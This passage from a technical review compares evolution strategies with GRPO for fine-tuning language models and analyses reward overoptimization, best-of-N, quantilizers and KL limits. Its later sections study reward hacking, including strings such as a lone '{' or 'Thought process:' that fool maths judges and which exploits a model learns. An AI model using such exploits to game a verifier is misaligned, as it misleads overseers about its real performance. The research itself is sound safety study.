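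The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement learning methods were tuned separately. The smallest model almost never solved a puzzle, so reinforcement learning had very few successes to reinforce, but some altered copies of the model evidently did a little better than others.

Later comparisons found smaller differences between the evolution strategy and GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown. It scored 75.1% after 100 updates of the evolution strategy and 78.6% after 300, compared with 74.5% with GRPO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave the two methods equal compute and found that GRPO usually gained more at pass@1, while the evolution strategy kept more of the rare solutions. After training on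 school maths, Llama-3.2-3B's average pass@1 on six tasks rose from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with the evolution strategy. Its pass@32 fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO but rose to 80.4% with the evolution strategy. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing from the evolution strategy on either measure.

### How a parent improves when its copies are all worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that the parent keeps improving even when almost none of its copies are better than it. The natural explanation for these results, that the update moves towards copies that happen to be better, is therefore wrong for most of a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies, a σ of 0.001 and an α of 0.0005, scoring every copy on the same 800 problems. At the start, a substantial share of copies beat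 the parent, but partway through that share fell to about zero and stayed there. The same thing happened with OLMo 2 7B, another language model, and with a network of only 60,000 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits. The effect was strongest when each copy was scored on many problems, so luck in the scoring doesn't explain it.

With a smaller σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies did beat the parent, but training made much less progress.

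Dailey and colleagues give three reasons why bad copies can produce good updates. The first is that the reward curves downwards around a trained model, so a large step in almost any direction lowers it. They made 300 random changes of various sizes to saved versions of the model. Around the untrained model, larger changes widened the spread of scores but left the average about the same. By the 100th update, larger changes clearly lowered the average, and by the 500th, the Sudoku copies at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the model they were copied from.

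Secondly, the copies' scores relative to each other still show which directions are promising. Fisher's model makes this easy to see. If θ is now the angle between a mutation and the direction of the optimum, the squared distance to the optimum after the mutation is

$$z^2+r^2-2zr\cos\theta$$

The r² term increases the squared distance by the same amount for every mutation of the same length. Only the last term depends on direction. If z = 1 and a mutation of length 0.4 points slightly towards the optimum, with a cosine of 0.15, the squared distance rises from 1 to 1.04, so the mutant is worse than its parent. A step a tenth as long in the same direction lowers the squared distance to 0.99.

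Random changes to a large model all have nearly the same length. With 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001, that length is about 84, and it typically varies by less than a thousandth of one percent. As long as the curvature is similar in most directions, the copies therefore incur about the same penalty, and their ranking reflects the directions of their changes. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing the same 300 directions at several sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do relatively well at a small one, although the correlation weakened as the sizes grew further apart.

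They then tried using only the best of the 30 copies, moving the parent in that copy's direction but shortening the step to the length of a normal update. The parent improved, even though the copy itself was worse than the parent. The improvement was smaller than with the full weighted average, which suggests the third reason, that averaging removes much of the random sideways movement.

### Fifteen thousand steps sideways

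Dailey and colleagues split each update into the part that points in the direction of steepest improvement and the part at right angles to it. In the simplest case, where the reward is a straight slope and the scores are exact, the expected sizes for a model with d weights are

$$\text{useful part}=\alpha,\qquad \text{sideways part}=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the parent moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does in the useful direction. The real ratio is higher because noisy scores and curvature shrink the useful part. With a single copy, the ratio would be about 84,000. Adding copies leaves the expected useful part unchanged and divides the sideways part by the square root of the number of copies. In the same model, the best-of-30 method does worse because the best of 30 random directions points only about two standard deviations towards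 improvement. A step in that direction makes about 37% as much useful progress as a step of the same length using the average.

An update with that much sideways movement can still help because the update is short. With these settings it has a length of about 7.6, or one eleventh of the distance from the parent to a copy. Near the parent, the useful part of a step gains reward in proportion to its length, while the curvature penalty grows with the square of the length. A step one eleventh as long therefore pays about 1/120 of the penalty. Dailey and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the expected change in reward:

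$$\frac{\alpha\,\|g\|^2}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}[Q^2]+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma^2}}}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}[Q]$$

‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope, Q describes the curvature in every direction, tr[Q] is the total curvature, and σ_ξ is the noise in the scores. The second term is the progress lost by moving sideways. Once there are enough copies to make this term small, adding more helps little. In the Sudoku experiment, this happened at around 30 copies.

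The number of copies needed also depends on the model and the reward. Ba and colleagues found that training reward differed between 16 and 64 copies by 3.5 percentage points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.3 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that training can succeed with N = 1 when the reward is a smooth measure of the model's predictions, but often needs about 30 when answers are scored only as right or wrong. They attribute this largely to tied rewards, which leave no difference to base an update on.

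Most of the sideways movement has little effect on the trained task because a large network has a huge number of directions in which its behaviour barely changes. Hoy and colleagues modelled the movement as a random walk, whose squared length after T updates is

$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

For their 4-billion-parameter model, with α = 0.00075, 100 updates and 30 copies, this predicts a total distance of 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO reached about the same accuracy while moving the weights a distance of only 1.0. Ba and colleagues found that they could undo most of the smaller weight changes after training with little loss in score. The largest changes produced most of the benefit, and were mainly in the attention layers and the layers that rescale the model's internal signals.

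The drift can still damage skills outside the training task. When Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Abdi et al., 2026) reports substantial forgetting and attributes it to the large, dense weight changes. Ba and colleagues found that other skills mostly survived, and suspect that Abdi et al. had overfitted a small training set. Distance in weights is clearly a poor substitute for distance in behaviour, but we can't tell from these studies how much forgetting to expect.

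### Why σ can be too small

How far the parent moves in an update depends on α, the number of weights and the number of copies, N. Changing σ has almost no effect on this distance, but it changes how much of the movement goes in a useful direction. So σ controls the search distance, while α and N control the update distance.

If σ is too small, the differences between copies are mostly noise. The copies always choose their most probable token, so their scores involve no luck in sampling, but a tiny change to the weights can flip an answer from right to wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the general direction of the change. If σ is too large, curvature dominates, and a copy's score no longer shows whether a short step in its direction would help. The best value in the model of Dailey and colleagues balances the two:

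$$\sigma_*=\left(\frac{2\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}[Q^2]}\right)^{1/4}$$

This value isn't very sensitive to noise in the scores. Halving that noise, for instance by using about four times as many problems, lowers the value by only 29%. In a Sudoku test with everything else fixed, performance fell at both small and large values of σ.

At the best σ, nearly every copy should be worse than its parent. If the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions and the slope explains little of the variation in scores, the average copy scores about five standard deviations below the parent. So we should expect the paradox late in training when the settings are well chosen.

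The one-fifth rule would presumably have the opposite effect from the one Rechenberg intended. With no successes at σ = 0.001, it would keep shrinking σ until a fifth of the copies beat the parent. With F = 1.5, thirty failures in a row would divide σ by about 21, taking it below the values at which Dailey and colleagues saw much slower training. This is an inference, since they didn't test the rule. Rechenberg's method needed copies that beat the parent because it replaced the parent with a successful copy, whereas the language-model version discards all its copies and needs only reliable differences between them.

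A candidate can therefore be informative without being worth copying. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers it keeps, and evolutionary searches over programs build on the programs they keep, so both need good candidates. An evolution strategy doesn't need its candidates to be worth copying, and it can test candidates about eleven times further from the current weights than the distance it then moves those weights. How far a loop should search therefore depends partly on how it uses the candidates.

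### Are there better models nearby?

Many random changes to a model's weights improve it on a task it hasn't yet trained on. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes at σ = 0.001 to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved a task by a given margin rose with the size of the model. Most of the improved copies were specialists, so a change that helped with maths might hurt chemistry or story writing. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts.

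This fits the paradox, because Dailey and colleagues also found plenty of better copies at the start of training. The share of better copies falls as the parent improves at the task.

Gan and Isola used their finding to develop RandOpt, a method without repeated updates. It makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of problems, and answers each new question by a vote among them. With equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But answering each question takes 50 times as much computation, and keeping only the best copy worked much less well. Part of the improvement was only in formatting. For a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, 19.0 percentage points came from putting the answer in the format the checker required, and 12.3 from getting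 more answers right.

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the method works without changing the weights. They left the model unchanged and gave each "copy" its own fixed list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, to add to the model's output scores before it chose the next token. One copy might slightly favour "so" over "thus" in every answer, for example. They then selected copies and had them vote as before. On MATH-500, using 1,000 copies and 50 voters, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. Changing the weights took 5,000 copies to reach 80.7%. In a wider comparison with equal budgets, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three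 of the other six.

Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7, followed by a vote among 50 answers, reached 77.7% on MATH-500. Averaging the weights of perturbed copies into one model reached only 62.0%. For a strong model, most of the benefit seems to come from voting among varied answers. Selecting which weight changes to keep matters more for weak models, whose unfiltered answers are too unreliable for a vote. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at most 34.3% with sampling and voting, and 37.4% with selected changes to its weights.

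The similarity arises because a small change to the weights affects the answer only by changing the output scores, and this effect is close to linear. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation predicted 89.7% of the cases where the altered model preferred a different next token. At σ = 0.006, it predicted only 25.3%, so larger changes have effects that a simple shift in the scores doesn't capture.

Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful specialists near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. Their result applies to selecting and voting, and doesn't explain the evolution strategy's gains. That method makes hundreds of updates that build on each other and produces a single model that answers without a vote.

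### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a string of symbols of the right length would score perfectly. GRPO sometimes produced this exploit when the penalty on KL divergence from the base model was zero or very small. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, yet it never produced the exploit in four runs at each of two settings. Its average rewards were 0.889 and 0.919, slightly higher than the 0.867 and 0.871 of the GRPO settings that produced the exploit.

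The 2026 ICML version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still lists reduced reward hacking among the method's advantages. Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that sampling token by token gives a model many chances to find an exploit, which reinforcement learning then rewards. The second is that an evolution strategy maximizes the average reward of the altered copies, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, so an exploit that works only at one precise setting of the weights should score badly.

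The second explanation is weaker than it looks. In the paradox experiments, the parent scored well above nearly all its copies, so training can evidently settle on behaviour that small changes to the weights disrupt. Some exploits would also survive such changes easily, such as a habit of always giving a very short answer, because they don't depend on precise weight values.

The way each method assigns credit suggests that evolution strategies may be slower than GRPO to pick up rare, isolated exploits, but no safer against general ones. GRPO gives a lone exploit in a group of failures a large advantage. In evolution strategies, a copy that fools the verifier on one of 800 problems gains only an eighth of a percentage point, which is easily lost among the other differences between copies. But an exploit that works on every problem would raise a copy's whole score, and the update would move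 towards it as readily as towards a real improvement.

One model and one crude reward are weak evidence for a general claim. GRPO also stopped exploiting the length reward when Qiu and colleagues raised the penalty, and one of the higher-penalty settings reached a reward of 0.911. A stronger test would train both methods against the same flawed verifier until they reached the same proxy reward, then count how many of the accepted answers were exploits.

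## How much selection can an imperfect reward bear?

Wider search finds exploits of the reward as well as solutions, but the number of exploits a loop trains on also depends on how it selects among its candidates.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and produces an exploit just as often. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 60% of the exploits. The model's *exposure*, the fraction of its attempts that are accepted exploits, is then 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006.

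If the loop keeps every accepted candidate, it keeps six exploits for every ten correct answers, so exploits make up 37.5% of the training data whether the loop draws a thousand candidates or a million. On an easy problem that the model solves half the time, the same rate of exploits per draw would make them only 0.12% of the data.

Now suppose the loop keeps only the highest-scoring of N candidates, and accepted exploits score higher than honest answers. The loop then keeps an exploit whenever the N candidates include at least one accepted exploit, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^N.

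| N | Winner is correct | Winner is an exploit | Winner is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| 1,000 | 34.7% | 45.1% | 20.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% | ~0% |

The chance of picking a correct answer peaks at about 35% near N = 980 and then falls almost to zero. It falls only because the exploits score higher than the correct answers. If the verifier passed or failed each candidate and the loop picked at random among those that passed, exploits would make up 37.5% of the passing winners at every N.

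Distance from ordinary sampling doesn't explain why the shares of exploits differ. Best-of-1,000 is closer to ordinary sampling (at most 5.9 nats away) than the set of all accepted answers is (6.4 nats), yet a larger share of its accepted winners are exploits (57%).

### Real reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against these proxies, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from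 the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant α reflects how fast the real reward rises at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors undo the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

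The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the real reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and the KL divergence is α²/4β². The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak is at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, the gain is gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain or do the same harm, so a safe limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

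Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in real reward by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the real reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with higher proxy scores then still raises the real reward, on average by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

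Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve described those results much better than a quadratic. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N, and introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best stopping point. The example with independent noise shows, however, that the fall depends on how the proxy errs.

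Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, real rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain in real reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. Even perfect use of the data can only pick out the best of those, and the best of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n). The limit on distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that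 logarithm and raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varied M from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the peak gold score for N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. These results support steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support the exact formula. The team selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and didn't test training.

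Their theory also shows how a proxy could avoid the fall. If the proxy scored each answer at its expected real reward given the data, the average proxy score would match the average real reward under any selection rule. An unfamiliar answer would get an unremarkable score. The problem arises when a proxy gives very high scores to answers for which there is little evidence.

### What coverage and reward error allow

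Some of the researchers who developed the theory of sharpening also worked out how much an imperfect reward can achieve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a proxy whose root-mean-square error is ε on the base model's ordinary answers. They compare the selected answers with those of some better target distribution π\*, and measure how well the base model covers that target:

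$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

If the target draws only from the best 1% of ordinary answers, in their usual proportions, C is 100. In the worst case, any selection method that relies on the proxy falls short of the target by at least ε√C/4.

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. A proxy can have an error of 0.05 while being perfect on 99% of answers and wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. If the best answers are in that 1%, the proxy is unreliable on the answers the loop should select.

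For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\epsilon)}{N}+\epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make a wrongly scored answer up to N times as likely. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, with C = 10 and ε = 0.01 the sum is smallest near N = 160. By N = 10,000 the second term has reached 1, the whole range of the reward. These are upper limits, but Huang and colleagues constructed problems where best-of-N does get worse in this way. On some problems even the best N leaves a shortfall of the order of ε^(2/3), which is 0.01, or ten times ε, when ε = 0.001.

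Their remedy is to penalize a different measure of distance, the *chi-squared divergence*, which here equals (C − 1)/2 with the selected distribution in place of the target. A standard inequality explains the choice. For any selected distribution, the proxy's average error is at most ε√C, so the penalty acts directly on the factor by which selection can magnify the error. The best distribution under a penalty of strength β is

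$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where r̂ is the proxy score and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's probability grows in a straight line with its score. Under a KL penalty it grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(r̂/β). With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty can favour the top-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one by a factor of 22,000, while the chi-squared rule never makes any answer more than 11 times as likely as before.

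The right β brings the shortfall down to the order of ε√C, which matches the limit for any method. Beyond a certain number, more samples only approximate the same distribution more closely, so raising N no longer risks making the results worse. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to achieve this guarantee no matter how strong it is.

In experiments on school arithmetic with 8,192 samples per problem, the benefit of selection depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6% compared with ordinary sampling, and the chi-squared method left it about the same. With the two largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the chi-squared method raised it by 12.0% and 12.4%. The comparison favoured the chi-squared method because Huang and colleagues tuned its β but fixed N. They suspect that the gap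 between the methods was small because answers were either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

### A defence of best-of-N

A year later, one of the same researchers argued that this analysis made best-of-N look worse than it should. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replaces the average reward with the *win rate*, the chance that a selected answer beats an ordinary one in a direct comparison. It also uses comparisons to measure the proxy's error, counting how often the proxy misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better. Many reward models learn from comparisons like these, and the absolute size of their scores has no clear meaning.

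By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier counterexamples used rare answers with large errors in their scores. Such errors can ruin an average, but a disastrous answer loses only one comparison, the same as a slightly disappointing one. The win rate is therefore a reasonable goal for chat, where most bad answers are merely unhelpful, but a poor one for an agent that might delete a user's files, since the deletion would count as one ordinary loss.

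Best-of-N can still get worse with a large N under this standard, so Sriraman and Block propose an alternative. The loop finds the score that only one in M of the base model's answers reaches, then samples from the answers above that threshold. In practice, it draws N answers and picks one at random from the top N/M. With M = 100 and 10,000 draws, it picks from the top 100. More draws only locate the threshold more accurately, so the risk of worse results depends on M. They also constructed cases where the chi-squared method has a far lower win rate than this rule.

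In the opening example, M = 625 keeps exactly the accepted candidates, of which 37.5% are exploits. A looser threshold of M = 100 also lets in many ordinary failures, so about 10% of the kept candidates are correct and 6% are exploits. At M = 2,000, only exploits remain. The rule removes the risk of drawing too many samples, but someone still has to choose how selective to be, and that requires some access to the real reward, such as a trusted checker on a small set of problems.

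### Quantilizers

The threshold rule has the same form as the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a way to limit much more powerful AI systems. Taylor was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* describes it, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Sriraman and Block's rule is a quantilizer with the base model as the trusted distribution and q = 1/M.

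Taylor proved a limit on the harm that such a system can do, even when the ranking ignores that harm completely. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 its hidden cost. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction the probability γ(a)/q and every other action zero. No action's probability therefore exceeds γ(a)/q, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\ =\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

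Suppose one in 100,000 of the programs a model writes deletes a user's files. If we select the top 1% by reward (q = 0.01), at most one in 1,000 of the selected programs deletes files, and the rate is that high only if every such program scores in the top 1%. If those programs scored highest, best-of-100,000 would select one 63% of the time.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit as best-of-100, but its average choice ranks above 99.5% of ordinary answers, compared with 99.0%. No method with that limit achieves a higher average score, since the quantilizer puts as much probability as the limit allows on the top answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is also larger, at 4.6 nats against 3.6, even though the limit is the same.

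The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in 100 ordinary actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose only disastrous ones. The derivation also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the bound doesn't cover the loss of hidden benefits that ordinary actions have and top-scoring ones lack. And if the top fraction contains only exploits, a quantilizer will pick an exploit.

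A training loop repeats its selection every round, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers and then becomes the next round's trusted distribution, each round can make an exploit up to 1/q times as common, and these factors multiply. After three rounds at q = 0.1, an exploit can be 1,000 times as common as in the base model. To keep the original guarantee, the loop would have to keep sampling from the base model, and would lose the benefit of the improved one.

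The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The objection is fair for an agent acting in the world, where nobody can write down a trustworthy distribution over actions. It is weaker for a language model answering one question, because the base model can supply the distribution and sampling from its top answers is easy.

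### Does a KL limit keep exploits out?

Penalizing KL divergence from the base model makes sense if the reward is wrong mainly on rare outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that even when a reward model is accurate on average, optimization can concentrate on answers whose scores are far too high. Those answers may have been rare or absent in the preference data, so a model that stays near its usual outputs will produce fewer of them.

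But discoveries are also rare outputs, and KL divergence doesn't distinguish them from exploits. Raising any kind of answer from one in 1,000 outputs to half of all outputs requires a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats, and raising it from one in a million requires at least 6.2. A limit of 4 nats therefore allows a one-in-1,000 solution to reach half of all outputs, but not a one-in-a-million exploit. If those frequencies were swapped, the same limit would hold back the solution instead of the exploit, so a KL limit is a useful filter only when exploits are rarer than the solutions the loop is looking for.

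It also offers little protection against occasional disasters. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. A quantilizer with q above 0.0001 would prevent a ten-thousandfold rise like this for every output.

The measured benefits of KL penalties are modest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the total drift and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they don't know why.

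### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward's errors are occasionally enormous. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily small. Such a model very rarely produces an output that the reward hugely overrates and otherwise behaves like the base model, so its real performance hardly changes.

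For example, suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A model can add at least 10 to the average reward by producing rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred. The base model produces such rewards once in a billion attempts, so this requires a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 attempts also adds at least 10, but requires only 0.0003 nats, because the reward grows faster than the divergence needed to reach it. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), both strategies require about 10 nats.

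Score thresholds have the same weakness. When the error is heavy-tailed and real quality is light-tailed, a very high score is almost always due to the error. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, as the threshold rises, the average real quality of the answers above it returns to that of ordinary answers. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving real quality, under somewhat stronger conditions on the tail. Weakening a KL penalty has the same effect.

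The paper then examined two open reward models. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found none that would make the strategy worthwhile. Using the best text 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search couldn't cover all possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

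Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety, because errors usually depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly but adds a lot of noise to the scores of mediocre ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers whose scores were raised by noise, so raising the threshold eventually yields no real improvement. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

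A pass-or-fail verifier can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no exploit can score more than 1, so the danger depends on how often exploits pass. Capping a reward is less attractive when the real outcomes are extreme. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes correcting the score instead of limiting how far the model searches from its own outputs. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers, on the assumption that the reward model is least reliable on them. But a correct solution can also be atypical, so the penalty has to reflect uncertainty about the score, not just rarity.

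Another option is to update the reward model as the language model moves. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would do to their reinforcement learning curve if a developer covered the total distance d in k equal stages and trained a new reward model for each. If the constants stayed the same and the distances simply added up, the final real reward would rise by

$$\beta\,d\,\ln k$$

Ten stages would add 2.3βd and a hundred would add 4.6βd. The formula must fail for very short stages, because the curve doesn't hold near zero. Where the formula holds, the benefit is greatest when β is large, which is also when a fixed reward model would do the most damage.

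## Which reward exploits does training pick up?

An imperfect verifier can accept many kinds of wrong answer, but a model may learn only one or two of them during training. Some language models that judge maths answers accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Developers can find such flaws by testing the judge, but they can't tell from those tests which flaws a model will learn to use. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* therefore tested whether exposure, the rate at which the model produces an exploit multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it, predicts which exploit a model learns first.

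### Predicting the first exploit

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on maths problems, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. They took 14 kinds of exploit from earlier work and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind. The model produced exploits in only 19 of 174,760 answers on its own, so any one kind was unlikely to become common in a short run. The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploits. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that each kind appeared once at each rate.

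Each training step used 256 answers. If a model writes "{" in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of those, about three answers per step are rewarded for this exploit. The researchers counted an exploit as learned once the share of test answers that used it and were accepted had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

The model learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first one it learned had the highest exposure in all 12. It was the exploit that the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one that the model produced most often in only two. Exposure also predicted the timing. If x is the number of rewarded exploits expected per step at the start, the first exploit took off at about step

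$$\frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

That gives step 138 for x = 2 and step 67 for x = 4, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps needed. In the 300-step main runs, no exploit with x below 1.92 took off. Each exploit that did take off had already earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would learn to exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on the model's normal attempts, and the judge it had been fine-tuned from scored 93.3%. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

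The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned models. The researchers therefore ran ten more and recorded their predictions first. In six of these, they planted only two exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that either the judge accepted the higher-exposure exploit less often or the model produced it less often. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would win and the range of steps in which it would take off.

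In the other four runs, a fixed rule rejected one exploit, as a developer's patch might. Exposure predicted three of the four winners, and acceptance rates alone predicted none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that had originally won, a different exploit took off only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

Initial exposure doesn't predict which exploits spread later. In six runs, a second exploit spread after the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. Once most answers in a GRPO group use an exploit that the judge accepts 69% of the time, only answers with a higher acceptance rate become more common. Some of the later exploits started with an exposure of only about one rewarded answer per step, so a developer who checked only the leading exploit would have missed them.

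This evidence comes from one small model, with known exploits and artificially raised starting rates. Larger models may find exploits that nobody has listed, and we can't measure the exposure of an unknown exploit in advance.

### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

All 12 runs in which the model learned an exploit used hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It learned none in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight. The GRPO formula explains much of this difference. If the verifier accepts a share q of the answers in a group, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)). An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of

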